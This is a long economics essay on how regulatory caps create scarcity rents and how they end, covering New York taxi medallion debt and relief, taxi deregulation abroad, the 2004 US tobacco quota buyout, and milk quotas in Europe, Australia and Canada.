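Suppose a driver buys a medallion for $1 million, using $200,000 of savings and an $800,000 loan, and its value then falls 85% to $150,000. The driver has lost all the savings and would still owe $650,000 after selling the medallion. The total loss of $850,000 is more than four times what the driver put in. A driver who had paid in cash would also have lost $850,000 but would owe nothing.

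The table compares this buyer with three other owners. All four medallions have lost $850,000 since the peak.

| Owner | Debt | Medallion's value minus debt |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in 1997 for $200,000, loan repaid | none | $150,000 |
| Bought in 1997, later borrowed $600,000 against it and spent the money | $600,000 | −$450,000 |
| Bought in 2014 for $1 million in cash | none | $150,000 |
| Bought in 2014 for $1 million, 80% borrowed | $800,000 | −$650,000 |

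Thousands of long-standing owners borrowed against their medallions, like the borrower in the table. As prices rose, lenders encouraged them to refinance, and many used the cash for a house or their children's college. One broker recalled owners walking out of the bank after half an hour with an extra $200,000. These owners collected their gain without selling, but the debt left them exposed to a fall in medallion prices, as late buyers were. In 2004 the city made a television commercial in which four cab drivers praised the medallion. Three of them later refinanced on much riskier terms and fell heavily into debt.

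Debt also left buyers unable to absorb a bad year. At the peak, typical buyers paid lenders about $4,500 of the $5,000 they earned each month, so a 10% fall in earnings left them nothing to live on. Many loans raised the interest rate to as much as 24% if the borrower had not repaid within three years. Lenders classed the debts as business loans, so borrowers had few consumer protections, even though they guaranteed the loans with everything they owned. By early 2019 Hoque had paid about $400,000 and still owed $915,000.

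More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by then, including 40% of those who bought at the February 2014 auction. Three medallion owners with heavy debts were among eight drivers who died by suicide in 2018. Credit unions that specialized in medallion loans also failed, costing the national credit union insurance fund more than $750 million.

### The 2021 relief deal

Mayor de Blasio at first declined to pay for a bailout. In March 2021 the city offered $65 million, enough for interest-free loans of up to $29,000 to about 3,000 owner-drivers. By late October it had helped restructure 144 loans. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, the drivers' union, wanted the city to guarantee every loan. Its members camped outside City Hall for weeks, and some went on a two-week hunger strike.

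The city gave in on 3 November, when *Mayor de Blasio, Senator Schumer, New York Taxi Workers Alliance* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2021) announced a city-funded loan guarantee. It was part of an agreement with the union and Marblegate, the investment firm that had become the largest medallion lender. Marblegate would write each loan down to $200,000. The Astoria Post reported that the average debt was $550,000 and that the city would pay $30,000 of the new balance, leaving the driver owing $170,000. The agreement set interest at 5% and capped payments at $1,122 a month, which pays off $170,000 in twenty years.

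Marblegate gave up large debts that it could not expect to collect, since few drivers could have repaid $550,000 and a medallion sold for about $80,000 at the time. In exchange, it received $30,000 in cash and a city-guaranteed loan for each debt. Before enrolment closed in January 2023, Senator Schumer said in a City of New York release that the programme had cancelled over $350 million of debt for more than 1,700 owners, or roughly $200,000 each. A 2022 extension covered owners whose loans came from other lenders.

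Relief for 1,700 owners at $30,000 each cost the city about $51 million, plus whatever it pays on the guarantees. Compensating every holder at the peak price would have cost about $13.5 billion. The relief cost so much less because the city based it on what owners owed rather than what they had lost. An owner who had paid cash in 2014 received nothing. Neither did owners whose lenders had already foreclosed, and lenders had foreclosed on at least 1,677 loans since the start of 2018. Kaplow's objection to compensation is especially strong here, because a future buyer who expects this kind of rescue would do best to borrow as much as possible.

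Credit still affects the price. The head of the commission testified that medallion prices ranged from $90,000 to $200,000 (citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025). Foreclosed medallions resold for about $135,000 on average and for as much as $170,000, depending partly on whether a lender would finance the purchase. Transfers rose from 777 in 2023 to 1,003 in 2024.

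### Dublin, Australia and Quebec

Elsewhere, governments opened entry by law, sometimes because a court forced them to. In 1999, Ireland's government planned to give each Dublin taxi owner an extra licence, which the owner could sell to a newcomer. Kay praised this as an "ingenious solution". But drivers of pre-booked cars, who wanted taxi licences, challenged the plan. In October 2000 the High Court ruled that the minister had no power to restrict numbers in this way. The government removed the limit within weeks and began issuing licences for a fee of 5,000 Irish pounds. Existing licences had been selling for around 90,000 pounds (about €114,000). The number of taxis in Dublin roughly tripled over the next two to three years.

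The Irish government refused to compensate owners for the lost value. Instead, it set up a hardship panel, which recommended payments of €3,000 to €15,000 to people in particular difficulty. The largest payment was about 13% of a licence's former price. An Irish court had already held in the 1990s that anyone who buys a licence accepts that the law may change its value.

Australian states paid more, though the amounts varied widely. Victoria opened entry in 2017 and paid A$100,000 for an owner's first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. Melbourne licences had sold for about A$500,000 at their peak. New South Wales first paid A$20,000 a licence, for up to two licences. Sydney licences had once cost around A$400,000, and after years of protest the state agreed in 2022 to pay A$150,000 for each. Both states raised money through a levy of about A$1 on each trip, including trips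 in app cars. The levy was easier to bear than the tax in the earlier example, which fell on taxi rides alone and had to replace the whole rent.

Taxi owners and drivers in several Australian states also sued Uber for having operated illegally before the reforms. In this case the new entrant, rather than the state, compensated holders for part of their losses. In 2024 Uber agreed to settle the claims of more than 8,000 people for A$271.8 million, about A$34,000 each before legal costs.

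Quebec abolished its taxi permits under a 2019 law and compensated owners based on what each had paid. A Montreal permit cost around C$200,000 at the peak. An owner who bought then could recover most of the price, while one who had paid C$50,000 decades earlier received about that much. This comes close to answering Galles's complaint that there is no fair way out of the trap, because it repays late buyers without paying early ones for a windfall. The province spent roughly C$800 million. Owners still sued for more, and in 2024 a trial judge found that Quebec had in effect expropriated the permits and ordered it to pay about C$144 million in additional compensation.

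### No right to be free of competition

American owners have had far less success in court. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and owners argued that cities had done this by letting Uber in. Judge Richard Posner wrote the two leading decisions for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, in October 2016.

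Posner accepted that a medallion is property, so a city could not simply confiscate it. But the holder owns permission to run a taxi, not a right to stop other people from carrying passengers by other means, just as a licence to run a coffee shop does not allow its owner to keep a tea shop from opening. Posner added that if established businesses had such a right, carriage drivers could have kept taxis off the streets. He also rejected the complaint that cities regulated app cars more lightly than taxis. App passengers sign up with a company beforehand, while someone who hails a cab gets into a stranger's car, so a city may reasonably set taxi fares and inspect taxis more strictly.

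Jacobs argues more narrowly that such claims fail because the new rules applied to app companies and left the medallions themselves alone. A city that capped the price of medallions at $150,000 might face a stronger claim, although the owner's loss would be the same. Jacobs thinks the courts should read the Constitution more generously, as a kind of insurance for people who invest heavily in property. But the second of Posner's cases went further than Jacobs's explanation suggests, because Milwaukee had lifted its own cap on taxi permits and the owners still lost. Minneapolis owners had lost a similar case in another federal appeals court in 2009.

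New York's owners never got a full ruling on their claim. The federal appeals court dismissed it because they had not first asked the state for compensation. The Supreme Court abandoned that requirement in 2019, but the other decisions suggest that the owners would have lost anyway. An American city can therefore usually lift a taxi cap without owing holders anything.

### The case for limiting taxis

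Most economists regard taxi caps as a way to enrich owners. Gallick and Sisk (1984), in *Specialized Assets and Taxi Regulation*, argued that limits on entry could also serve passengers. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a trip will cost the driver, so without fixed fares both sides waste time looking for a better deal. Visitors are also easy to overcharge, since they don't know the way and won't be back. A standard fare solves these problems, but it leads drivers to refuse unprofitable trips and spend less on their cars. The city therefore also needs rules about accepting passengers and maintaining vehicles, and a way to punish drivers who break them.

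In this account the medallion works as a deposit. Gallick and Sisk imagined a $15,000 cab and a $50,000 medallion, with money earning 10% a year. Suspending the cab for a month costs its owner $125 in lost return, or less if the car has another use. Suspending the medallion too raises the penalty to $542. Other drivers gain passengers when a rival is off the road, so they will report anyone who works during a suspension. Before the First World War, cities could rely on licensing drivers, but cheap mass-produced cars made it too easy for others to enter the trade.

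Seattle's deregulation offered some support for limiting entry. After the railway station opened its taxi rank to all drivers in 1979, independent drivers loitered inside looking for customers and clashed with cheaper fleets. At the airport, drivers refused short trips and quoted different fares for the same journey. The station restricted its rank to selected companies again in 1983.

The argument is stronger for fixed fares and penalties than for New York's cap. A refundable $50,000 deposit would discipline drivers just as well without limiting their number. By the same calculation, a $1 million medallion raises the cost of a month's suspension to over $8,000, far more than the purpose requires. Gallick and Sisk expected regulators to keep medallion values steady by issuing more as demand grew, but New York issued no more for almost sixty years. Their example also assumes that the owner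 drives the cab, while most New York drivers lease.

They mentioned in passing that a national taxi brand, run like a fast-food chain, might protect passengers without regulation. Uber later came close to this. Its app shows the fare in advance, records the route and lets passengers rate the driver, so even a visitor deals with a company that has a reputation to lose. Any justification the cap had for booked rides is now much weaker, though a passenger who hails an unknown car at the kerb still lacks these protections.

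### Resistance and the next substitute

Kay wrote in 2004 that New York could not deregulate taxis because doing so would wipe out owner-drivers' savings. The city kept the cap, but the owners lost their savings anyway. Holders had been effective at protecting the medallion. A former head of the commission described the trade as one of the best-connected industries in the city, and a spokesman for Bloomberg said it had fought "every reform tooth and nail". But the cap they defended covered only yellow cabs, and passengers could ride in other cars. By the time the city capped app cars too, there were about nine app cars and other hired cars for every medallion.

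Uber also changed the balance of lobbying that Olson described, because a company that expects to profit from entry can campaign on a scale that passengers never could. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the two companies spent that amount lobbying New York State officials in six months. Most of the money went to a campaign on car insurance, so the total is better evidence of their resources than of their interest in taxi rules.

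The old opponents have since found common interests. Yellow cabs joined Uber's app under a 2022 deal (Goodman 2025, *How are yellow taxis doing in 2025?*). In October 2026 the drivers' union, Uber and Marblegate, which now owns more than 2,000 medallions, jointly asked the state for a drivers' health fund. Drivers receive little of any remaining scarcity rent. According to the city report described in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh 2026), yellow cab drivers take home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax, not much more than Uber and Lyft drivers, and weekly lease payments have risen by 32% since 2022.

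Waymo's driverless taxis are the next substitute for medallion cabs, but opponents have so far kept them out of New York. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten other American cities. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes its absence to the mayor, the unions and the taxi lobby. Governor Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis elsewhere in the state, but withdrew the plan after an outcry. Keeping Waymo out protects the roughly $100,000 that a medallion is still worth, but it cannot restore the $900,000 that owners have already lost.

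## The 2004 US tobacco quota buyout

In October 2004 Congress abolished a cap on tobacco dating from 1938 and promised about $9.6 billion to quota owners and growers. Like New York's cab owners, they had been losing business to competitors outside the cap, in this case foreign growers. But the tobacco quota owners sold their rights to the government while those rights were still worth something, which is the way out Tullock recommended in 1978.

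### Price support and quotas tied to land

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 combined a guaranteed minimum price, called the support price, with a limit on sales. The Department of Agriculture gave farms with a history of growing tobacco a share of the national total, at first in acres and later, for the main types, in pounds. According to Mathis and Snell in *Tobacco in Transition*, officials measured the fields, and farmers had to destroy whatever they had planted beyond their allotment. At auction, a buyer had to bid at least a cent a pound more than the support price. If nobody did, a growers' cooperative bought the leaf at the support price with a government loan and stored it for later sale. Each year the department set quotas low enough to make buyers pay the support price or more.

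Each quota was tied to a particular farm. After 1962 growers could buy or rent quota without farming the land it came with, but usually only within the same county. From 1986 growers who rented quota for flue-cured tobacco, the larger of the two main cigarette types, had to rent the land as well. Production could not move to lower-cost counties, so quota rents varied with local costs. In the 1990s they ranged from nothing in some high-cost counties to 50 cents a pound or more in low-cost ones.

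### Landlords and growers

The first quota holders were all growers. As they retired or died, they or their heirs kept the quota and rented it out. By the time of the buyout, about 359,000 quota owners no longer grew tobacco, while 57,000 farms still grew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. Nearly all of these growers owned some quota, but few owned enough to cover their whole crop. In the mid-1990s, flue-cured growers rented 67% of the quota they used, and growers of burley, the other main type, rented 56%.

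Tullock's argument does not fully fit the landlords. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra explain in *The Post-Buyout Experience* (2009) that only active growers could buy quota, so landlords had either inherited it or kept it after they stopped growing tobacco. Some had paid for it while farming, and others had inherited a transitional gain. An heir would lose as much from abolition as someone who had bought quota late, but had a weaker claim to sympathy.

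Between 1997 and 2004 the government cut the basic quota by 52% for flue-cured tobacco and 57% for burley. Growers had barns and machinery to pay for, so they bid against one another to rent the quota that remained. The average rent for flue-cured quota rose from 37 cents a pound in the mid-1990s to 63 cents in 2003, and the average for burley rose from 33 cents to 57 cents.

The Congressional Research Service considered outside aid the main reason growers could afford such high rents, and much of that aid therefore ended up with their landlords. After settling with the states over the medical costs of smoking, cigarette makers agreed to give growers and quota owners $5.15 billion over twelve years, known as Phase II payments. Congress added $860 million in emergency aid and spent about $625 million to take over unsold tobacco from the 1999 crop, which the government eventually buried in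 landfills.

### Why reform became possible

The programme had begun to destroy the rents it was meant to protect, and owners who defended the cap were defending an asset that shrank almost every year. A formula based on past prices and costs kept the support price high when demand fell, so the department had to cut quotas. High prices then drove away more buyers, which led to further cuts. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart 2005) called this a "downward spiral". Foreign leaf rose from 38% of the tobacco in American-made cigarettes in 1995 to nearly 60% in 2004.

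The decline also divided the programme's former supporters. Growers paid 25% to 40% of what they received for tobacco in quota rent, so those who rented most of their quota could gain from abolition even if prices fell, while landlords would only lose. There were enough landlords to block any reform that did not compensate them. Some health campaigners also favoured the quota because it limited the supply of tobacco.

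Congressman Charlie Rose suggested a buyout in 1994. Later in the decade, Senator John McCain's national tobacco bill included two versions of one, but the bill failed. In 2001 a presidential commission of farmers, health advocates and rural development experts proposed a buyout paid for by a cigarette tax of about 17 cents a pack for five years. Two House bills modelled on its report would have replaced quotas with licences that only active growers could hold and nobody could rent out. They would also have kept the support price, so growers who stayed would have collected compensation and kept the extra income from limited supply. Other bills would have opened the market completely. Several bills failed in 2002, and none passed in 2003, when the estimated cost of the leading proposals ranged from $11 billion to $15 billion.

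Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, began lobbying Congress in 2002 for a buyout coupled with authority for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco products. Health groups wanted the FDA to have this authority, and farm leaders hoped that including it would win votes for the buyout from states that grew no tobacco. But rival manufacturers campaigned against the combined plan because they expected that limits on marketing would protect Philip Morris's market share.

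In 2004 the sponsors attached the buyout to the American Jobs Creation Act, a corporate tax bill that Congress was expected to pass before the election. The House and Senate sent different versions to the negotiators.

| | Senate version | House version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to quota owners | $8 a pound | $7 a pound | $7 a pound |
| Payment to active growers | $4 a pound | $3 a pound | $3 a pound |
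| Approximate cost | $12 billion | $9.6 billion | up to $10.1 billion |
| Who paid | manufacturers and importers | the Treasury | manufacturers and importers |
| Later limits on growing | permits that nobody could sell or lease | none | none |
| FDA regulation | yes | no | no |

The negotiators adopted the lower payments from the House bill but required the tobacco industry to fund them. They dropped FDA regulation of tobacco, so Philip Morris had to help fund the buyout without getting the regulation it had asked for.

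### Whether the owners were overpaid

The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004 paid whoever owned a farm when the law took effect $7 for each pound of the farm's 2002 basic quota. Growers received $3 for each pound they had been allowed to sell in 2002, reduced by a third for each year from 2002 to 2004 in which they grew no tobacco. A grower who owned all the quota he used received both payments, or $10 a pound. The payments came in ten equal annual instalments from 2005. *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach 2005) put the owners' share at $6.7 billion and the growers' at $2.9 billion. The law also ended the remaining Phase II payments, worth about $2.6 billion, so the net addition to farm incomes was about $7 billion.

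Owners received the $7 over ten years, so at 5% interest it was worth about $5.41 at the start. Those who wanted cash at once could assign their payments to a bank. *Some Implications of the Tobacco Buyout* (Reaves, 2005) calculated that they would get 81% of the total if the bank discounted at 4%, and about 68% at 7.5%.

Even $5.41 was more than twice the recent sale price of quota. In Kentucky in 2001, quota sold for an average of $2.58 a pound and leased for an average of 62 cents, or 24% of the sale price. With interest at 5%, the price formula attributes the other 19 percentage points to the cuts and the risk of abolition that buyers expected. The law also protected owners from the cuts by basing payments on 2002 quotas. For the two main types of tobacco, owners received about $8.20 for each pound of quota that remained in 2004.

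Late buyers generally recovered their money. Reaves describes a farmer who paid $100,000 for 50,000 pounds of quota in 1997 and then lost half of it to quota cuts. The buyout paid $175,000 over ten years for the remaining 25,000 pounds, equivalent to about $135,000 paid at the start. Since 1997, the farmer had also collected rent on the quota or saved rent by using it.

Economists have disagreed about whether $7 was too much. In *The Not-So-Simple Economics of Production Quota Buyouts*, Schmitz, Haynes and Schmitz (2016) compared the combined payment of $1 a pound per year with an annual rent of about 60 cents, and concluded that holders received roughly $400 million a year too much. They also cite Leerberg, who argued in 2006 that owners should have received $1.26 a pound per year, or $12.60 in all, which is the value at 5% interest of a 63-cent annual rent that lasts forever.

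Both calculations depend on how long the rent would have lasted. Schmitz and colleagues in effect assume that quota would last ten years, and they count the growers' payment as compensation for quota that many growers did not own. Leerberg's figure fits a quota that never shrinks and Congress never abolishes. Between these extremes, $5.41 is a fair price for a 60-cent rent if owners could expect to lose about 6% of it each year. Quotas for the two main types fell by nearly 8% a year between 2002 and 2004, and Congress might also have ended the programme without paying anything. On this estimate, the owners were overpaid, though by much less than the 2001 sale price suggests. Rents per pound had been rising, which is the strongest argument for a higher figure, but aid that was due to end had supported them.

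The $3 for growers is harder to justify as compensation. In 2005 the price of flue-cured tobacco fell by 37 cents a pound and burley by 43 cents. Dohlman and colleagues estimate that quota rents in 2004 were 66 cents for flue-cured and 52 cents for burley. A grower who had rented all his quota no longer paid that rent, so he gained 29 cents a pound on flue-cured and 9 cents on burley, before receiving any payment. A grower who had owned all his quota lost 37 or 43 cents, which was less than the market rent for the quota. This is consistent with van Kooten's point about milk quotas. Growers with high costs may still have had to stop, but for many others the $3 was a reward for supporting the reform or help in retiring.

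### Who paid for it

The source of the money determines who gains from a buyout. If the Treasury pays, the crop becomes cheaper and its buyers gain at taxpayers' expense. If a tax on each pound of the crop must raise the full old rent, buyers gain nothing until the tax ends, as in the taxi example. Schmitz and colleagues show that a tax larger than this restricts output even more than the quota did. In their model of a tobacco buyout funded by such a tax, total losses exceed total gains by $91 million a year.

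The actual law avoided this problem by charging manufacturers and importers according to their share of American sales of tobacco products, regardless of where the leaf came from. American leaf could therefore become cheaper at once, and leaf sold abroad carried no charge. The assessment came to about 5 cents a pack, while the leaf in a pack cost about 2.5 cents, according to Dohlman and colleagues. Even free leaf would not have offset the assessment on cigarettes sold in the United States, so smokers or shareholders bore the difference.

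A second model by Schmitz and colleagues, in which manufacturers fund the payments without raising the price of leaf, is closer to how the law worked. They estimate that abolition without compensation would have cost owners and growers $414 million a year and saved manufacturers $454 million. With the payments, owners and growers gained $547 million a year and manufacturers lost $507 million. The net gain is $40 million a year in both cases, which is small compared with the nearly $1 billion transferred annually. These figures depend on assumptions about how strongly supply and demand respond to price, which differ from those in the first model.

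Cheaper leaf only partly explains why a manufacturer would support such a plan. Before the law passed, the Congressional Research Service calculated that a price cut of 60 cents a pound would save American manufacturers $270 million a year. Over ten years, that saving and the cancelled Phase II payments would cover only about half of the assessment. Philip Morris's interest in regulation, and in how its competitors would fare under it, probably mattered too. The industry's 2003 settlement of a price-fixing suit by growers had also included $5 million for lobbying Congress to pass a buyout.

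### Fewer farms, larger fields

More than half of tobacco growers, about 27,000, gave up the crop within a year. The number of burley farms fell from 39,000 in 2004 to about 13,000 in 2007. Many older growers had stayed in business only because they expected a payment.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flue-cured price, per pound | $1.84 | $1.47 | $1.75 |
| Burley price, per pound | $1.99 | $1.56 | $1.66 |
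| Output of both, million pounds | 814 | 584 | 701 |
| Flue-cured acres harvested | 228,000 | 175,000 | 223,000 |
| Burley acres harvested | 153,000 | 100,000 | 98,000 |

The average flue-cured farm grew 32 acres of tobacco in 2004 and 84 in 2007, and the average burley farm went from 5 acres to about 10. Part of this increase came from small farms leaving, but the farms that stayed also expanded. In *Policy Reform in the Tobacco Industry*, Foreman and McBride (2011) found that flue-cured farms still growing tobacco in 2008 had expanded by 50% since 2004, from 61 acres to 92, and burley farms by 26%.

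Tobacco also moved to places where it was cheaper to grow. North Carolina's share of flue-cured acreage rose from 66% to 76% by 2008. Pennsylvania, which had reported no burley before 2005, became the third-largest burley state.

In 2008, total output was still 14% below its 2004 level, although economists had expected it to rise once farmers could plant freely. Lower prices and a weaker dollar helped exports grow, but American manufacturers kept reducing their use of domestic leaf. Some health campaigners had defended quotas as a restraint on smoking, but cheaper leaf was unlikely to increase smoking much because leaf accounted for so little of the price of a cigarette.

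### The peanut buyout of 2002

Congress had bought out the peanut quota two years earlier. The quota limited sales for food within the United States, but from 1981 anyone could grow extra peanuts for export or for crushing into oil. The peanut programme, too, was vulnerable to foreign competition. Trade agreements signed in the 1990s were opening the American market, and the agreement with Mexico would eventually remove all tariffs on Mexican peanuts.

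About 75,000 people owned peanut quota, while fewer than 9,000 farms grew peanuts. The Treasury paid owners 55 cents a pound over five years, or $1.3 billion. Dohlman and colleagues cite an estimate that this equalled 24 years of average rent. By the same kind of calculation, the $7 a pound for tobacco equalled 16 years of rent for flue-cured and 21 for burley. Unlike tobacco growers, peanut growers received no payment for having grown the crop. They became eligible for the subsidies that maize and cotton farmers already received, including a guaranteed price of $355 a ton. The old guarantee was $610 a ton for peanuts within the quota and $132 for the rest.

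Peanut prices fell by about 30%, and by 2007 more than a third of the farms had stopped growing peanuts. The remaining farms planted two-thirds more acres on average. The average yield rose by 17% as planting moved to more productive land, and in 2008 the United States harvested its largest crop to date. The peanut case shows that a cap can end without shrinking an industry, but also that ending a cap need not end public support. It largely fits Crampton's worry that a government might pay farmers off and then subsidize them again, although the new subsidies were part of the original deal.

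### Whether a buyout invites more claims

Some critics thought Congress should have paid nothing. Pasour argued that a market price did not give quota owners a legally protected property right, so the government had nothing to buy. Another objection is that paying one group encourages others to expect payment. Holders of other quotas will then resist reform until they are offered a buyout, and their expectations will raise its cost, as with the taxi permits.

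Tobacco provides some evidence for this. According to Foreman and McBride, struggling growers kept farming because they expected a buyout and knew that most proposals included money for active growers. The peanut buyout was also an obvious model. In 2004, the USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Peanut Sector Adapts to Major Policy Changes* suggested that peanut growers' experience could inform similar reforms for tobacco, although it was about how farmers adapt rather than what the government owed them.

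Canada's experience is more worrying. In 2005 it bought out some of its tobacco growers, who bid the price at which they would give up their quota. Demand kept falling, and the remaining growers kept calling for another buyout. In 2008 the government offered them $1.05 a pound, or 286 million Canadian dollars in total, and nearly all of them accepted and promised to leave the industry. The government paid for a nominal quota of about 271 million pounds, although Ontario's growers sold only 22 million pounds in 2009. But some of those who had taken the money continued to farm under licences that other people had taken out, and in 2010 Ontario's output more than doubled.

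The best argument for paying is that refusing would probably have kept the American cap in place and led to further requests for help. Tobacco quota owners and growers had already come to expect money after the Phase II payments and the emergency aid, neither of which ended the programme. Few other American farmers could make a similar claim, because a 1996 farm law had removed supply controls from most major crops and the peanut quota had ended in 2002. The biggest remaining claims of this kind were in Canada, where dairy farmers held quota with a market value of about 23 billion Canadian dollars.

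A government can also limit the harm from compensation through how it calculates payments. Kaplow worries that compensation encourages people to overinvest in risky assets, but nobody could create more tobacco quota. The 2004 law also based payments on 2002 quotas, so owners could not enlarge the total claim. The growers' payment did more harm because growers received the full rate only if they had produced tobacco every year through 2004, which rewarded them for postponing their exit. Canada's first buyout left the quota system running, so the remaining growers still had quota to sell, whereas the United States had no tobacco quota left to buy after 2004.

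## Milk quotas in Europe, Australia, Canada and California

In the 1980s, dairy farmers in the European Community, Canada, California and parts of Australia held quotas that earned them more than an open market would have paid. Europe and Australia have since abolished their quotas, but Canada still has them. California kept paying its quota holders after it joined a federal pricing system that has no quota.

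### Europe's temporary measure

The European Community introduced milk quotas in April 1984, originally for five years. It had promised to buy surplus butter and milk powder at guaranteed prices, and farmers were producing far more milk than people wanted. The quotas capped each country's output. When a country exceeded its cap, farmers who were over their own share paid a levy that made the extra milk unprofitable. Ministers extended the quotas several times, for the last time in 2003, when they set 31 March 2015 as the end date.

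After so many extensions, farmers had little reason to believe the new date. But the 2003 reform also cut the guaranteed price of butter by 25% and of milk powder by 15%, and gave farmers direct payments from the EU budget to cover part of the loss. Lower support prices made the right to produce another litre less valuable. In 2008 ministers confirmed the end date and agreed to raise national quotas by 1% a year for five years. When milk prices collapsed in 2009, farmers poured milk onto their fields in protest and several governments wanted to halt the increases, but the European Commission refused. It was also legally easier to end the quotas than to extend them, because they would lapse unless the Commission proposed another extension and ministers voted for it.

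Once buyers believe a quota will end on a set date, its price should equal the present value of the rent it will earn before then. At 5% interest, a quota that earns 10 cents a year is worth €2.00 if it lasts forever, 77 cents with ten years left, 43 cents with five, and less than 10 cents in its last year. Dutch quota roughly followed this pattern, falling from about €2 a kilogram around 2000 to less than 50 cents by 2010, though part of the fall came from a shrinking yearly rent. British quota cost more than 50 pence a litre in the mid-1990s but was almost worthless years before 2015, because British farms no longer produced enough milk to reach the national limit.

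The EU paid no compensation for the quotas themselves. A Dutch farmer who bought quota at €2 in 2000 and earned 10 cents a year from it had recovered only €1.50 by 2015, before interest. But most of that loss came gradually over the fifteen years, so farmers had little quota value left to defend by 2015.

The cap still restricted some farmers. Twelve countries exceeded their quotas in the final year, and their farmers owed €818 million in levies. EU output rose 2% to 3% in 2015, with much larger increases in the Netherlands and Ireland. Irish output grew by more than half within seven years.

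The average EU milk price fell from about 40 cents a kilogram at the start of 2014 to under 26 cents in July 2016. Abolishing the quotas contributed to the fall, but Russia had also banned European dairy products in August 2014 and Chinese demand had weakened. The price had also fallen to about 25 cents in 2009, when quotas were still in force. In 2016 the EU set aside €150 million to pay farmers 14 cents for each kilogram by which they temporarily cut their output. By late 2017 the price had mostly recovered, and the EU did not bring the quotas back.

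In 2018, three years after milk quotas ended, the Netherlands introduced a cap with a different purpose that created another scarcity rent. Dutch farmers had enlarged their herds so much that the country exceeded its limit on phosphate from manure, which pollutes water. The government gave dairy farms tradable phosphate rights, based mainly on the number of cattle they had kept in July 2015. Farmers soon paid well over €100 per kilogram for these rights, and a cow needs about 40 kilograms, so permission to keep one more cow cost at least €4,000.

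### Australia's levy on milk

Australian states set a high price for drinking milk, while milk for cheese, butter and powder sold at close to world prices. In New South Wales, Queensland and Western Australia, quotas determined how much each farmer could sell at the higher price. Victoria produced most of the country's milk and exported much of it as dairy products, so its farmers had less to lose from open competition. In late 1999 they voted for deregulation by a large majority. The constitution protects trade between states, so cheap Victorian milk would have undercut the regulated price in the other states. They ended their controls on the same day as Victoria, 1 July 2000.

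Australia funded the change with a levy of 11 cents a litre on retail drinking milk, which ran from July 2000 to February 2009. Jerke (2014), in *Lactose Intolerance*, puts the total aid at A$1.75 billion. According to the Montreal Economic Institute's proposal *Ending Supply Management with a Quota Buyback* (2017), the levy equalled half of the expected fall in retail prices. Consumers could therefore pay less from the beginning and get the rest of the saving when the levy ended.

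The government based the payments on each farm's deliveries in 1998–99. Farmers received 46.23 cents per litre of drinking milk and an average of 8.96 cents per litre of manufacturing milk, paid in 32 quarterly instalments. A farm that had delivered 300,000 litres of drinking milk and 500,000 litres of manufacturing milk would have received about A$183,000 over eight years. The standard limit was A$350,000 per farm. MEI equates the payment with about three years' lost rent, and notes that some farmers borrowed against the instalments to restructure at once.

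This formula ignored what farmers had paid for quota. Someone who had bought it in 1999 received no more than a neighbour who had got it free decades earlier. Australia therefore did less for late buyers than Quebec did when it repaid taxi owners what each had spent. But the formula gave money to Victorian farmers who had never held quota, which widened support for the plan.

The number of dairy farms in Australia fell from about 12,900 in 2000 to 7,900 in 2008. Output rose to a record 11.3 billion litres in 2001–02 and then declined during years of drought, so deregulation alone can't explain the changes in farm numbers or output. According to Jerke, 45% of producers had expanded their herds by 2001.

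### Canada's quota and its price ceiling

Canada's national system dates from 1972 and combines quotas with regulated farm prices and high tariffs. Jerke puts the tariffs at 246% on cheese and about 300% on butter. The first holders received their quota for free. Today one unit of quota lets a farmer deliver one kilogram of butterfat a day, roughly the output of one cow.

The price of a unit of quota depends on the province. After the price doubled in Ontario in the decade to 2004, the farmers' marketing board imposed a tax on quota sales in 2006 and a firm price ceiling in 2009. Van Kooten reports a ceiling of $24,000 a unit in Ontario, Quebec and the Maritime provinces (amounts here and below are in Canadian dollars). In British Columbia and Alberta, which had no ceiling, a unit sold for $38,500 and $40,375 respectively in May 2018.

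Canadian farms deliver about 1.1 million kilograms of butterfat a day. Even at only $24,000 per kilogram of daily quota, the country's dairy quota would be worth about $26 billion, and higher prices in the western provinces would bring the total closer to $30 billion. That is around $3 million for each remaining dairy farm.

The ceiling keeps part of the scarcity rent out of the price. Suppose a unit earns $3,000 a year and farmers would pay $40,000 for it, a return of 7.5%. A buyer who gets it for $24,000 earns 12.5%. Late buyers make an exceptional profit in this case, contrary to Tullock's argument, but few farmers want to sell at the capped price. Meilke and Cairns estimated that the 2006 tax reduced the quota traded in Ontario the following year from about 9,500 units to 6,900. In their model, a firm ceiling wasted $1.08 for every dollar it transferred to buyers.

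A ceiling also makes abolition look cheaper than it is. A government could offer $24,000 a unit and call it the full market price, but the farmer in the example would still lose $3,000 a year.

### Paying for small openings in the market

Canada has let in more foreign dairy products through three trade agreements. According to Van Kooten, it conceded 2% of its market in the agreement with Europe, 3.25% in the Pacific agreement and 3.59% in the agreement with the United States and Mexico (CUSMA). In return, the federal government promised dairy farmers about $3.2 billion, with additional money for processors. The Government of Canada's *Compensation for Supply-Managed Sectors* calls the policy "full and fair compensation".

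At that rate, compensating farmers for losing the whole market would cost $36 billion, more than all the quota is worth. The comparison is rough, since growing demand offset some of the lost sales, but the government has set a generous precedent. Unlike the American tobacco buyout, these payments left the quotas in place, so farmers who were compensated for losing part of their market can still ask for more if they lose the rest.

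Processors and importers also have an interest in the system. A limited amount of foreign cheese can enter at a low tariff, and holders of the import permits can buy it at world prices and sell it at protected Canadian prices. Mussell (2026) explains in *A Slice of the Market* that giving these permits to domestic processors can soften the effect of imports on how Canada allocates milk to its plants. It also gives the processors a scarcity rent of their own.

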